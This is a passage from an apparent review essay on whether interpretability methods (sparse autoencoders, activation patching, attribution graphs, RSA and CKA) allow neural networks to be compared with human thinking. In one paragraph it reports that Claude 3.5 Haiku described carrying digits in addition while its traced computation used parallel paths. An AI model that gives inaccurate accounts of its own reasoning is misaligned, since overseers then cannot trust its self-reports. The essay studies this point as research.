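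Some of the improvement could also come from the search itself, because searching thousands of features in each of 26 to 42 layers for the best combination will turn up some that fit by luck. Hu and colleagues report that combinations spread over more layers didn't score higher, which addresses part of this concern. A stronger test would run the same search on arbitrary groups of words and measure how much lower the scores are.

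### Typical birds and yellow shovels

Most people would call a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether SAE features reflect such judgments, using typicality ratings that psychologists collected in the 1970s.

Researchers gave a language model short sentences such as "This is a robin" and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active on the final noun. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of features active for both, divided by the number active for either. If "bird" activates 40 features, "robin" activates 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. The researchers then ranked the members of each category by their similarity to the category's name and compared the ranking with human ratings. In most categories the correlation was close to zero.

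The mismatch with typicality may arise before the SAE is applied. Rankings based on the model's ordinary activations also failed to match typicality, so the information might be missing from those activations or hard to extract. The measure is also crude. It counts a barely active feature the same as a very active one, and a word that the model splits into several tokens collects features from all of them, which can lower its similarity to everything else. A robin may also be typical because it resembles most other birds, which is different from resembling the word "bird".

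Bolik and colleagues got better results with broad categories. They grouped the words by similarity and compared the groups with the human categories. SAE features recovered the categories to some extent, but no better than the ordinary activations did. An SAE that isolated the concepts people use should have outperformed the activations.

In a further experiment, adding adjectives to a noun usually switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's features, with larger losses as more adjectives were added. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect the features for "shovel" to stay active and some for "yellow" to join them. Absorption might explain some of the loss, if a feature for yellow tools replaced a more general one, but SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern. In the middle layers, around 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer,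 so the model may already have used the information.

### Do the features form a hierarchy?

Grandien and colleagues tested whether SAE features for images form hierarchies like "rooster, chicken, bird". They linked a narrow feature to a broad one if the broad feature was nearly always active when the narrow one was. They then checked, among other things, whether the narrow feature's images were more alike than the broad feature's, whether narrow features linked to the same broad feature were related, and whether the activation strengths of a narrow feature and its broad feature rose and fell together.

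Six kinds of SAE trained on three image encoders mostly produced hierarchies with only two levels. The exception was an SAE trained to work with several different numbers of active features. On CLIP, 1,147 of the 3,341 features in its hierarchy were at the third level or deeper, compared with 80 of 2,120 for a standard TopK SAE.

Absorption was common, even though the procedure for linking features excluded the pairs in which it was most severe. Grandien and colleagues also found a gradual form, in which a broad feature stays active but weakens as a narrower one strengthens. For example, a bird feature would weaken as a rooster feature strengthened.

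Some of the groupings were sensible and others were strange. One hierarchy placed roosters, hens and eggs under chickens, and chickens under birds, but it also included angels under birds, probably because of their wings. Another put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under one feature. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and English uses the word "pool" for both swimming and billiards. In an odd-one-out task with pictures of a swimming pool, a pond and a billiard table, most people would surely pick the billiard table.

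To score these hierarchies, the researchers used an image model's embeddings, not human judgments, to measure how similar images were. They did check their measures of structure against ImageNet's category hierarchy, which people designed.

### What stands in for people

HowNet contains experts' descriptions of word meanings. Like the written hierarchy that Boggust and colleagues used, it leaves out differences between individuals. Hu and colleagues found words that plainly fit a sememe but lacked it in HowNet, so some of the features' apparent errors were gaps in the dictionary. Typicality ratings come from ordinary people, but averaging hides their disagreements, and the ratings don't show the reasons behind them. A penguin might score low because it can't fly or because the raters seldom saw one.

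These tests also don't apply the same analysis to networks and people. The network's features come from an SAE, whereas the human data are definitions, ratings or categories, and none of the studies trained an SAE on human data. An SAE can in principle process any collection of vectors, and researchers have tried it on fMRI data, but scanning provides far less data than SAEs usually need.

Even with enough data, a difference between a person's features and a network's would be hard to interpret, because two SAEs trained on the same network can disagree about a third or more of their features. Researchers would have to show that the difference is larger than the one between two SAE runs on the same data before attributing it to the person and the network.

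## Can tracing a whole network's computation be compared with human thinking?

Probes and sparse autoencoders show what a layer's activations stand for, but not how the network gets from one layer's activations to the next and then to an answer. To study this, researchers look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. The human counterpart would be the steps in a person's thinking.

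### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the score for "are" minus the score for "is" measures how far it favours the plural. The researcher runs both sentences, then runs the first again with one component's activations replaced by those from the second:

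effect = M(x) − M(x with the component's activations replaced)

Here x is the first sentence and M is the difference between the scores. Suppose M is 3 for the plural sentence and −2 for the singular one. If the replacement lowers M from 3 to 0.5, the effect is 2.5, which is half the difference between the sentences. The component therefore probably matters a lot for telling singular from plural. A patched activation at least comes from a real input, while setting an activation to zero, as in the removal experiments, may put the network in a state that no real input produces.

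To follow the information from one component to another, researchers can patch a single connection and leave the rest alone. Testing every connection this way takes too many runs, so they often estimate the effects from the network's derivatives:

effect ≈ (∂M/∂h) · (h_first − h_second)

Here h is the vector that travels along the connection. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every connection. The strongest connections make up the circuit, which researchers test by patching everything outside it. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

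### Attribution graphs

The components in these experiments are usually large blocks that each do many things, so patching can locate a step without revealing what it does. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that uses features instead. They applied it to a small 18-layer language model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024.

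Such models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the vector at each token. The method starts by replacing the MLPs with a more interpretable substitute, a cross-layer transcoder. It produces a few active features, as a sparse autoencoder does, but learns to predict the MLPs' output instead of rebuilding its own input:

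a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) · x(l))

ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) · a(1) + … + W_dec(l→l) · a(l)

x(l) is the vector that reaches layer l, a(l) lists the feature strengths there, and ŷ(l) is the predicted MLP output. The sum runs over all layers up to l because a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

The substitute makes mistakes, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction at every layer and token. They also keep the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, the same as in the original model. The substitute then gives exactly the original output, but only because the corrections supply whatever the transcoder missed, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

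The next step is to build a graph whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the corrections and the possible outputs. A feature's influence on a later feature is its strength multiplied by the weight between them, and the later feature's total input is the sum of these influences. For example, if a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 3 and another feature contributes −1, the total input to "say Austin" is 4.

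Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers calculate how much each node affects the output through all paths and prune those with the least effect. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand.

The last step is to intervene on the original model, because the substitute may reach the same answer in a different way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it seems to use the state as an intermediate step.

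### How much do the graphs capture?

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Without the corrections, the best substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident.

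Interventions broadly supported the graphs over short distances. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. But when the researchers made the same change in the substitute model and the original, the results diverged more with each layer.

The method fails on some prompts because it doesn't explain attention patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between features.

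Other groups have since built their own versions. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open software library and reports that in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 80% of the influence from the input tokens reaches the output without passing through a correction. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a substitute for a model with 0.6 billion weights predicted the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 50%, because the model and prompts were different. Vision models, which researchers compare with people more often, have been difficult to substitute. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that substitution worked well in late layers, but performance got worse when it covered all layers and all parts of the image.

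The most serious criticism is that many of the features active in late layers are close copies of single units. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which examined 13 published transcoders. The copies accounted for 58% of late-layer feature activity in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 83% in the largest. They were also more reproducible than the other features. In one pair of training runs with about 32,000 features each, about 94% of the copies recurred, compared with about 9% of the other features.

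Ameisen and colleagues found that single units were a much worse substitute for a model's MLP layers than transcoders were. Shabalin and Piotrowski reversed this result on one measure by keeping only the most active units and training a simple correction to their output. This matched the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, although transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs better and were far better at representing specific two-word phrases. A graph can therefore contain features that describe the text well but help little in explaining how the model computes its answer.

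It is also unclear how far the successes generalise. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites evidence that a circuit can fail when the inputs change.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is well suited to tracing because researchers can test a feature on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and describe its behaviour on those sums completely. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimates the size of the answer, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "a sum near 92". Another computes the last digit, going from "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to "ends in 5". Near the output, the paths combine to give 95. The estimate can be rough because numbers that end in 5 are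 ten apart, and 95 is the closest one to 92.

The features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" work like entries in a memorised table. The model needs some such intermediate step, because a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b). It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side of the equation is positive, so at least one term on the right is positive too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it couldn't stand for "the sum is 5".

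Interventions supported the separation between the paths. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a first number ending in 6, the estimate of size stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98. The final 8 matches 9 + 9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. But reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

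The model uses the same table even when it hasn't been asked to add. One feature from the table was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. Volume 1 would have appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

They also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method children learn at school. Yet the graph for its answer contained the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

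The model's explanation is therefore poor evidence about its own computation. The school method is what teachers prescribe, and nobody measured whether people use it mentally, so we can't conclude that people add differently from the model. Someone who adds 36 and 59 mentally might add 60 and take away 1, then describe carrying when asked to explain. Lindsey and colleagues compare a traced computation with standard human algorithms and note one similarity, which is that many people have also memorised single-digit sums.

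It is hard to establish whether a network carries when it adds, even with full access to the network. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, looked for a carry in a Llama model by swapping activations between sums. A signal appeared in the middle layers, but it was probably the tens digit of the answer, which always changed with the carry in those tests. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely separate circuits for each digit position, and *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models hold the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it. These studies used different models, so all three accounts, including Anthropic's, could be right.

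### What behaviour can reveal about a person's method

As with probes, nobody can repeat these interventions on a person. Researchers can give people and a model the same sums, which meets the requirement for identical stimuli, but the human data consist of errors, response times and verbal reports, none of which is equivalent to a circuit.

Different methods can produce the same error. A person who answers 85 to 36 + 59 might have forgotten to carry the 1. Or they might have combined a last digit of 5 with a rough estimate of 89, since 85 is the closest number to 89 that ends in 5. Errors over many sums could rule out one of these methods, because forgetting to carry only affects sums that need a carry, whereas a poor estimate could also turn 32 + 57 into 79. But there may be other methods that predict the same errors.

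*AI-rithmetic* (2026) analysed the errors of several language models on long additions. Most came from misaligned digits or from carries in borderline cases, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. These two causes accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The borderline errors largely fitted a rule in which each borderline carry fails independently with probability p, so the chance of getting n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if p = 0.02, the chance of getting ten right is about 82%. The analysis requires only the answers, so researchers could repeat it on people.

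A circuit may be of little use for comparing a model with people, because it can reproduce the model's correct answers without its errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on GPT-2 with sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", where the answer should be "Anna". Four circuits agreed with the full model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Adding 63 omitted pieces to one circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and hardly changed its agreement on correct answers. The gap was smaller on some other tasks, and one circuit had none. Still, researchers who compare a circuit's errors with people's should first check that the full model makes the same errors.

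People's errors are also noisy. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) compared which trials a model and two groups of people got wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.01 with one group and 0.08 with the other, but the two groups also agreed only weakly with each other.

The distribution of response times can distinguish between some explanations that fit the same average. In *Distributional signatures of computation*, van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues (2026) compared how long a person and three models took to find a small emoticon among black and white pixels. One model looked in random places, another looked where the target seemed most likely to be, and the third was a small neural network that scanned part of the image at a time and rechecked promising places. Average time rose roughly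 in line with image size for the person and all three models, but the distributions differed. The neural network's distribution was closest to the person's, which had many short times and a long tail of slow ones. This favours the neural network over the other two models, but the data came from a single participant, and an untested model might fit just as well.

People's response times also include more than the computation being studied. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) compared the computing time a vision network used for each image with how long people took to label it. Among the 60% of images that people labelled fastest, the correlation was only 0.15. People had to find the right label on the screen and click on it, which probably added about a second to their response times.

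No published study seems to have tested a circuit traced in a trained network against people's behaviour on the same task. The neural network in the search experiment doesn't count, because its designers built the mechanism in and so didn't need to trace it.

Perhaps the closest attempt is *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026). Kisako and colleagues extracted circuits for ten tasks in five language models, then measured how far the circuits overlapped and whether a circuit for one task could do another. Sums written in digits and in words used similar circuits, but calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and spelling it out used different ones. The circuits for arithmetic and grammar were largely separate. The researchers compare this with evidence from people, including a 2005 study in which patients with severe damage to their grammar could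 still do arithmetic with nested expressions. They collected no human data, and the similarity concerns only which abilities are separate. A person and a network could both keep arithmetic apart from grammar but add numbers by different methods, for example if only the person carried the 1.

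## What do similarity scores tell us, and what do they leave out?

Similarity scores compare two systems using only their responses to the same stimuli. Researchers don't have to know which unit corresponds to which neuron, so these scores have become the usual way to compare networks with people, with brains and with each other.

### Three common scores

Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced RSA in 2008. The score is the correlation between the two systems' similarity matrices, which list how similar the responses to every pair of pictures are:

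Mᵢⱼ = yᵢ · yⱼ

RSA = correlation of Mᵢⱼ in system a with Mᵢⱼ in system b, over all pairs i < j

Here yᵢ is the pattern of responses to picture i. Some researchers correlate the patterns instead of taking dot products, or compare only the rank order of the pairs. A layer of 4,096 units and a brain region of 500 voxels both give a 100 × 100 matrix for 100 pictures, so they can be compared despite their different sizes. The human matrix can also come from behaviour alone, for example by having people arrange pictures on a screen with similar ones close together.

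Linear CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts from the same dot products but first subtracts each unit's average response:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼᵃKᵢⱼᵇ / √(Σ (Kᵢⱼᵃ)² · Σ (Kᵢⱼᵇ)²)

Kᵃ and Kᵇ are the two matrices, and the sums include each picture's similarity to itself. The score is 1 if the matrices are the same apart from their scale.

Linear prediction skips the matrices and learns to predict one system's responses from the other's:

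ŷ = Wx + b

R² = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

An encoding model predicts voxel values from a layer's activations, using weights and constants fitted to the data. Its R² compares its squared errors with those from always predicting the average response. A layer with at least as many units as there are pictures can usually fit any responses to those pictures perfectly, even random ones, so researchers penalise large weights and calculate R² on new pictures. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a related result by Kornblith and colleagues that, with that many units, a score unchanged by any reversible linear transformation generally can't distinguish two networks.

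### The same score for different reasons

Take a fire engine, a taxi, a strawberry and a banana. Suppose that people group them by category, network A groups them by category and colour, and network B groups them by category and shape, with the fire engine and banana both long and the other two compact. If a pair has similarity 1 when the system groups it together and 0 otherwise, the matrices contain these values:

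| Pair | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine, taxi | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strawberry, banana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fire engine, strawberry | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Taxi, banana | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fire engine, banana | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Taxi, strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both networks have a correlation of 0.5 with people but −0.5 with each other, because they differ on everything outside the two category pairs. Someone who saw only the two 0.5 scores might think the networks were alike.

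The other measures don't distinguish the networks either. Suppose each system has one unit per property, with an output of 1 or −1. People have a category unit, A has category and colour units, and B has category and shape units. CKA with people is 0.71 for both networks. A linear model predicts the human unit perfectly from either network, since each contains a copy of it. Predicting either network from the human unit gives an R² of 0.5, because the human unit predicts the network's category unit but not its other one.

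Similarity scores can meet the requirements of using the same stimuli and the same analysis for both systems, but they don't show in which respects the systems agree. Methods that split a similarity matrix into dimensions are meant to recover that information. Researchers can also test one property at a time, as Kamitani (2026) did in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*. In a simulation, an artificial "brain" represented five properties of a stimulus: horizontal position, vertical position, size, orientation and colour. One model kept only the two positions and another kept only the other three properties. Both scored 0.99 on a measure based on the best-matching direction in the two systems. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gave scores of 0.57 and 0.72, which differ but don't show which properties each model lacks.

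Kamitani's test checks whether a change in one property, such as a shift to the left, has matching effects in the brain and the model. It predicts the change in brain activity, translates it into the model's activations and compares the result with the change predicted directly for the model. A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and 1 means agreement no better than for shuffled pairs. The models scored about 0.02 for properties they kept and 0.57 for those they lacked.

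In a comparison of fMRI data from five people with three vision networks, the property with the best score was whether something is alive (0.39, where lower is better), and the next best scored 0.52. The second score is only slightly better than the score of about 0.58 for a simulated model that kept none of the properties.

### Agreement with odd-one-out choices

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, tested many vision networks against an earlier release of the odd-one-out data from Hebart and colleagues, with 1.46 million choices. For each set of three pictures, they calculated the cosine similarity of every pair in the network:

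s(i, j) = xᵢ · xⱼ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖)

Of three pictures, the network's odd one out is the one outside the most similar pair. If the similarities are 0.8 for fire engine and taxi, 0.5 for taxi and banana, and 0.3 for fire engine and banana, the odd one out is the banana. The network's accuracy is the share of human choices it matches. Random guessing would score 33.3%, and because people disagreed with each other, the highest possible accuracy was about 67.2%.

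Networks that were better at classifying ImageNet photographs were hardly any better at matching people (correlation 0.099). Size and architecture made almost no difference, but networks with the same architecture and different training objectives differed clearly in how accurately they matched people. Networks trained on images with text, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, also agreed more with people.

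The networks may have contained more of the relevant information than their raw similarities suggested. Muttenthaler and colleagues used some of the human choices to learn a linear transformation of each network's activations, which can't add information that the activations lack. The transformation substantially improved agreement on new pictures and on two other datasets. Agreement was good for properties related to food and animals, but weak for those related to sport or royalty.

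### Training networks on human similarities

The next step was to change the networks themselves. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues fitted a linear transformation of a large vision model's activations to people's odd-one-out choices. The transformed model matched 61.7% of choices on test data. They then used it as a "teacher", generating odd-one-out predictions for many new triplets of ImageNet photographs and training other networks to reproduce both the predictions and the uncertainty in them.

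To test the result, the researchers collected new human choices at three levels. Broad triplets contained three different kinds of thing, and fine triplets contained three things from one category. Boundary triplets contained two things from one category and one from another, to test whether the network could identify the odd one out.

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Agreement among people |
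|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

A network can score above the level of agreement among people because the majority's choice counts as correct, and individuals often choose differently. The largest gains were for broad triplets. Before the training, one network placed lizards near some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background, but afterwards it placed them near other animals.

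The networks were trained to imitate human choices, so their better agreement with those choices is partly expected. Response times are more informative because the training didn't use them. On broad triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and how long people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The trained networks were also better at classifying images from a single example per class in 32 of 40 tests.

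### Identical features, low scores

Two networks can receive a low similarity score even if they encode exactly the same features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) proves this for networks in superposition.

Here is a small example with two units and three features:

| Feature | Direction in network A | Direction in network B |
|---|---|---|
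| Animal | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Round | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |

If one picture has only the "animal" feature and another has only "red", the similarity between their activations is 0.8 in network A and 0 in network B. Yet in both networks, the direction of the activations shows which feature is present. RSA and CKA scores therefore depend both on which features the networks represent and on how each network arranges them.

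In general, let z be the list of feature strengths and A the matrix whose columns are the features' directions, so the activations are y = Az. The similarity of two pictures is then

yᵢ · yⱼ = zᵢᵀGzⱼ, where G = AᵀA

G contains the overlap between every pair of directions. Liu and colleagues show that with many pictures, both scores approach

score ≈ Σ GᵃGᵇ / √(Σ (Gᵃ)² · Σ (Gᵇ)²)

where the sums run over matching entries. The features themselves have dropped out and only the packing remains. In the small example, the score is 3.72/5 = 0.74.

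If two networks with m units each represent the same n features in independent random directions, their expected similarity score is about m/(m + n). For 100 units and 1,000 features, that is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. Two networks that share fewer features can score higher if they have more units per feature. For example, two networks with 500 units each that share only half of their 1,000 features have an expected score of about 0.17.

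The proof assumes that the pictures are independent samples, that activations are a linear mixture of features, and that these features average zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The figure of 0.09 also assumes that the two packings are unrelated, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may often be false. For example, the brains of different people and even different species contain similar edge-detecting and face-selective cells. Two networks with similar training may also pack their features in similar ways.

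Sparse autoencoders trained on simulated activations recovered most of the agreement missing from the raw scores when the features were sparse enough. Liu and colleagues also tested the method on the image models DINO and CLIP, and for most pairs of layers the learned features agreed better than the raw activations. But they trained the autoencoders to reconstruct each model's activations from the other model's features as well as from its own, which would favour agreement. The result therefore fits the theory but does not show how much superposition lowers scores in real networks.

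### Different organisation, high scores

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. For some of the networks, they added a term to the training loss that made hidden units respond more similarly if they responded most strongly to the same digit. These networks developed separate groups of units that each responded mainly to one digit, while units in the ordinary networks responded more gradually to several digits.

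To measure this difference, they represented each unit as a point, placing units with similar responses close together. They then compared the shapes of the two clouds of points by matching them as well as possible and measuring how closely the distances within them agreed. Their index is 1 when the clouds have the same shape.

| Measure, relative to ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Networks with grouped units |
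|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Index of internal organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |

These are averages over 20 training runs. The networks with grouped units also used more separate pathways for each digit. They were slightly worse at recognising heavily blurred digits (28.2% against 31.8%), although the difference wasn't significant at any single level of blur.

The formulas for RSA and CKA imply that they can miss such a difference, because rotating a layer's activations leaves every dot product the same, as in the example of the bicycle, the unicycle and the giraffe. Bertram and colleagues add an example in which training produced the difference. With a much stronger grouping term, RSA fell to 0.90 and CKA to 0.94, so the scores are somewhat sensitive to it. The experiment used a shallow network and an easy task, and the grouping term also changed the units'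 connections and how sharply they responded.

The missed difference may not matter to someone who wants to know which pictures a network treats as alike, but a high RSA score is weak evidence that a network and a brain divide the work among their units in the same way.

### Matching a brain region and its relations to other regions

Quite different models often get similar scores when compared with real brains. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people who watched over 1,000 three-second videos. For most brain regions, several models scored about as well as the best one, even though they differed in architecture, training data and objective. With linear prediction, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did in almost every region.

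Höfling and colleagues therefore added a second test. They took one person's activity in a region such as V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and scored its similarity to every visual region in another person. This list of scores is the region's alignment pattern. These patterns were similar across people and differed between regions. A model layer that matches V1 should have roughly the same pattern.

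Suppose one person's V1 has a similarity score of 0.8 with another person's V1, 0.6 with the neighbouring area V2 and 0.2 with a region that responds to faces. A model layer that scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 with the same three regions matches V1 equally well, but the correlation between the two patterns of scores is only 0.14. Höfling and colleagues compared such patterns using RSA and found that no model matched people as closely as people matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had the highest ordinary scores overall, did poorly for most regions.

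The test is also limited because a correlation ignores how steeply the scores fall. A layer with scores of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 has nearly the same score for V1 and the face region, yet its correlation with the person's pattern is 0.98. Some of the difference between models and brains might also come from the scanner. Blurring between neighbouring regions affects both people's data but not the model's activations, so it could make the human patterns more alike. Even so, the result shows that a good score for one region is weak evidence that a model works the way that region does.

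### Are networks becoming more alike?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of the real world on a cave wall. Photographs and sentences are like different shadows of the same things, so models that learn enough from either should end up with similar representations. If this also holds for brains, as the paper suggests, better networks should also have representations more like people's.

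Their main measure counts shared neighbours. For each item, it finds the k most similar items in each network and calculates the overlap:

score = (number of neighbours in both lists) / k

One similarity score compares a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. If the two lists share two items, the score for that photograph and caption is 0.2. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. Better language models also agreed more with vision models on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Huh and colleagues argue that a representation good enough for many tasks has to satisfy more constraints, so fewer representations qualify, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one.

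Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher scores by chance. CKA is well above zero for unrelated activations if a layer has many units relative to the number of pictures. For two layers of 1,000 random units each, compared on 1,000 pictures, the expected score is about 0.5. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

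Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling which picture goes with which caption and repeating the whole analysis. If t is a score that only about 5% of shuffled results exceed, the corrected score is

(score − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if the score is below t. For example, a CKA of 0.6 with t = 0.5 becomes 0.2. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

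In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) dispute even this. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the collection, so two models can agree because the collection contains nothing more similar. In a collection that small, a photograph of a car may have other cars as its neighbours in both models. With millions of photographs, a vision model might find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. When they increased the collection to 15 million items, the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

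Koepke and colleagues also added recent language models to the original comparison. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, agreement with vision models had levelled off, although the old trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well. Over all ImageNet pictures, RSA between image and text models reached 51–58% of the level for two vision models, but it reached 77–85% within single classes, where one would expect the details to matter most.

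Several papers question what convergence between representations means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but notes that convergence is linked to performance only when it is measured by shared neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons changed whether a measure was local or global at the same time as whether it used neighbours or distances. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that nobody can assess the linear representation hypothesis until its supporters specify which differences between representations count. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that two models with similar internal structure don't necessarily represent the same thing.

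I think the narrower claim, that image and text models agree on broad groupings, has good support.

The evidence for a single shared representation is much weaker. Agreement between image and text models also does not carry over directly to people. Before their extra training, the vision networks in the odd-one-out study agreed with people least about broad categories.

### The argument that hard tasks force agreement

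In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give the strongest theoretical reason to expect convergence. An easy task has many possible solutions, but a hard one may have so few that any two networks that solve it must be alike. They prove a version of this for two networks that solve the same task.

The proof distinguishes weak alignment, in which a linear map turns one network's layer into the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual units match apart from their scale. A unit that outputs max(0, t) has a bend in its response where t crosses zero. Suppose that linear maps connect the two networks both before and after this step. A linear map can't create or remove a bend, so the bends in the two networks have to coincide, and this requires the units to match. The guarantee covers only units that the task makes the network use:

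share of units that match ≥ (units the task requires) / (units in the layer)

If a layer has 100 units and no network of that design can solve the task using fewer than 80 of them, at least 80% must match. A second theorem states that if the final layers match linearly and no layer contains redundant units, the match extends back through the earlier layers, with rare exceptions. On this view, the choice between measures matters much less than critics think.

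RSA and CKA are a partial exception, because they depend on how many copies of a unit a network has. Suppose network A from the four-object example had ten identical colour units instead of one. Its RSA score with people would fall from 0.5 to −0.42, while linear prediction of the human category unit would still be perfect. Yamins and Nayebi propose removing such redundancy before comparing similarity matrices. They also cite Soni and colleagues' comparison of many models, in which scores from linear prediction, RSA and CKA correlated with each other at only 0.64 to 0.73.

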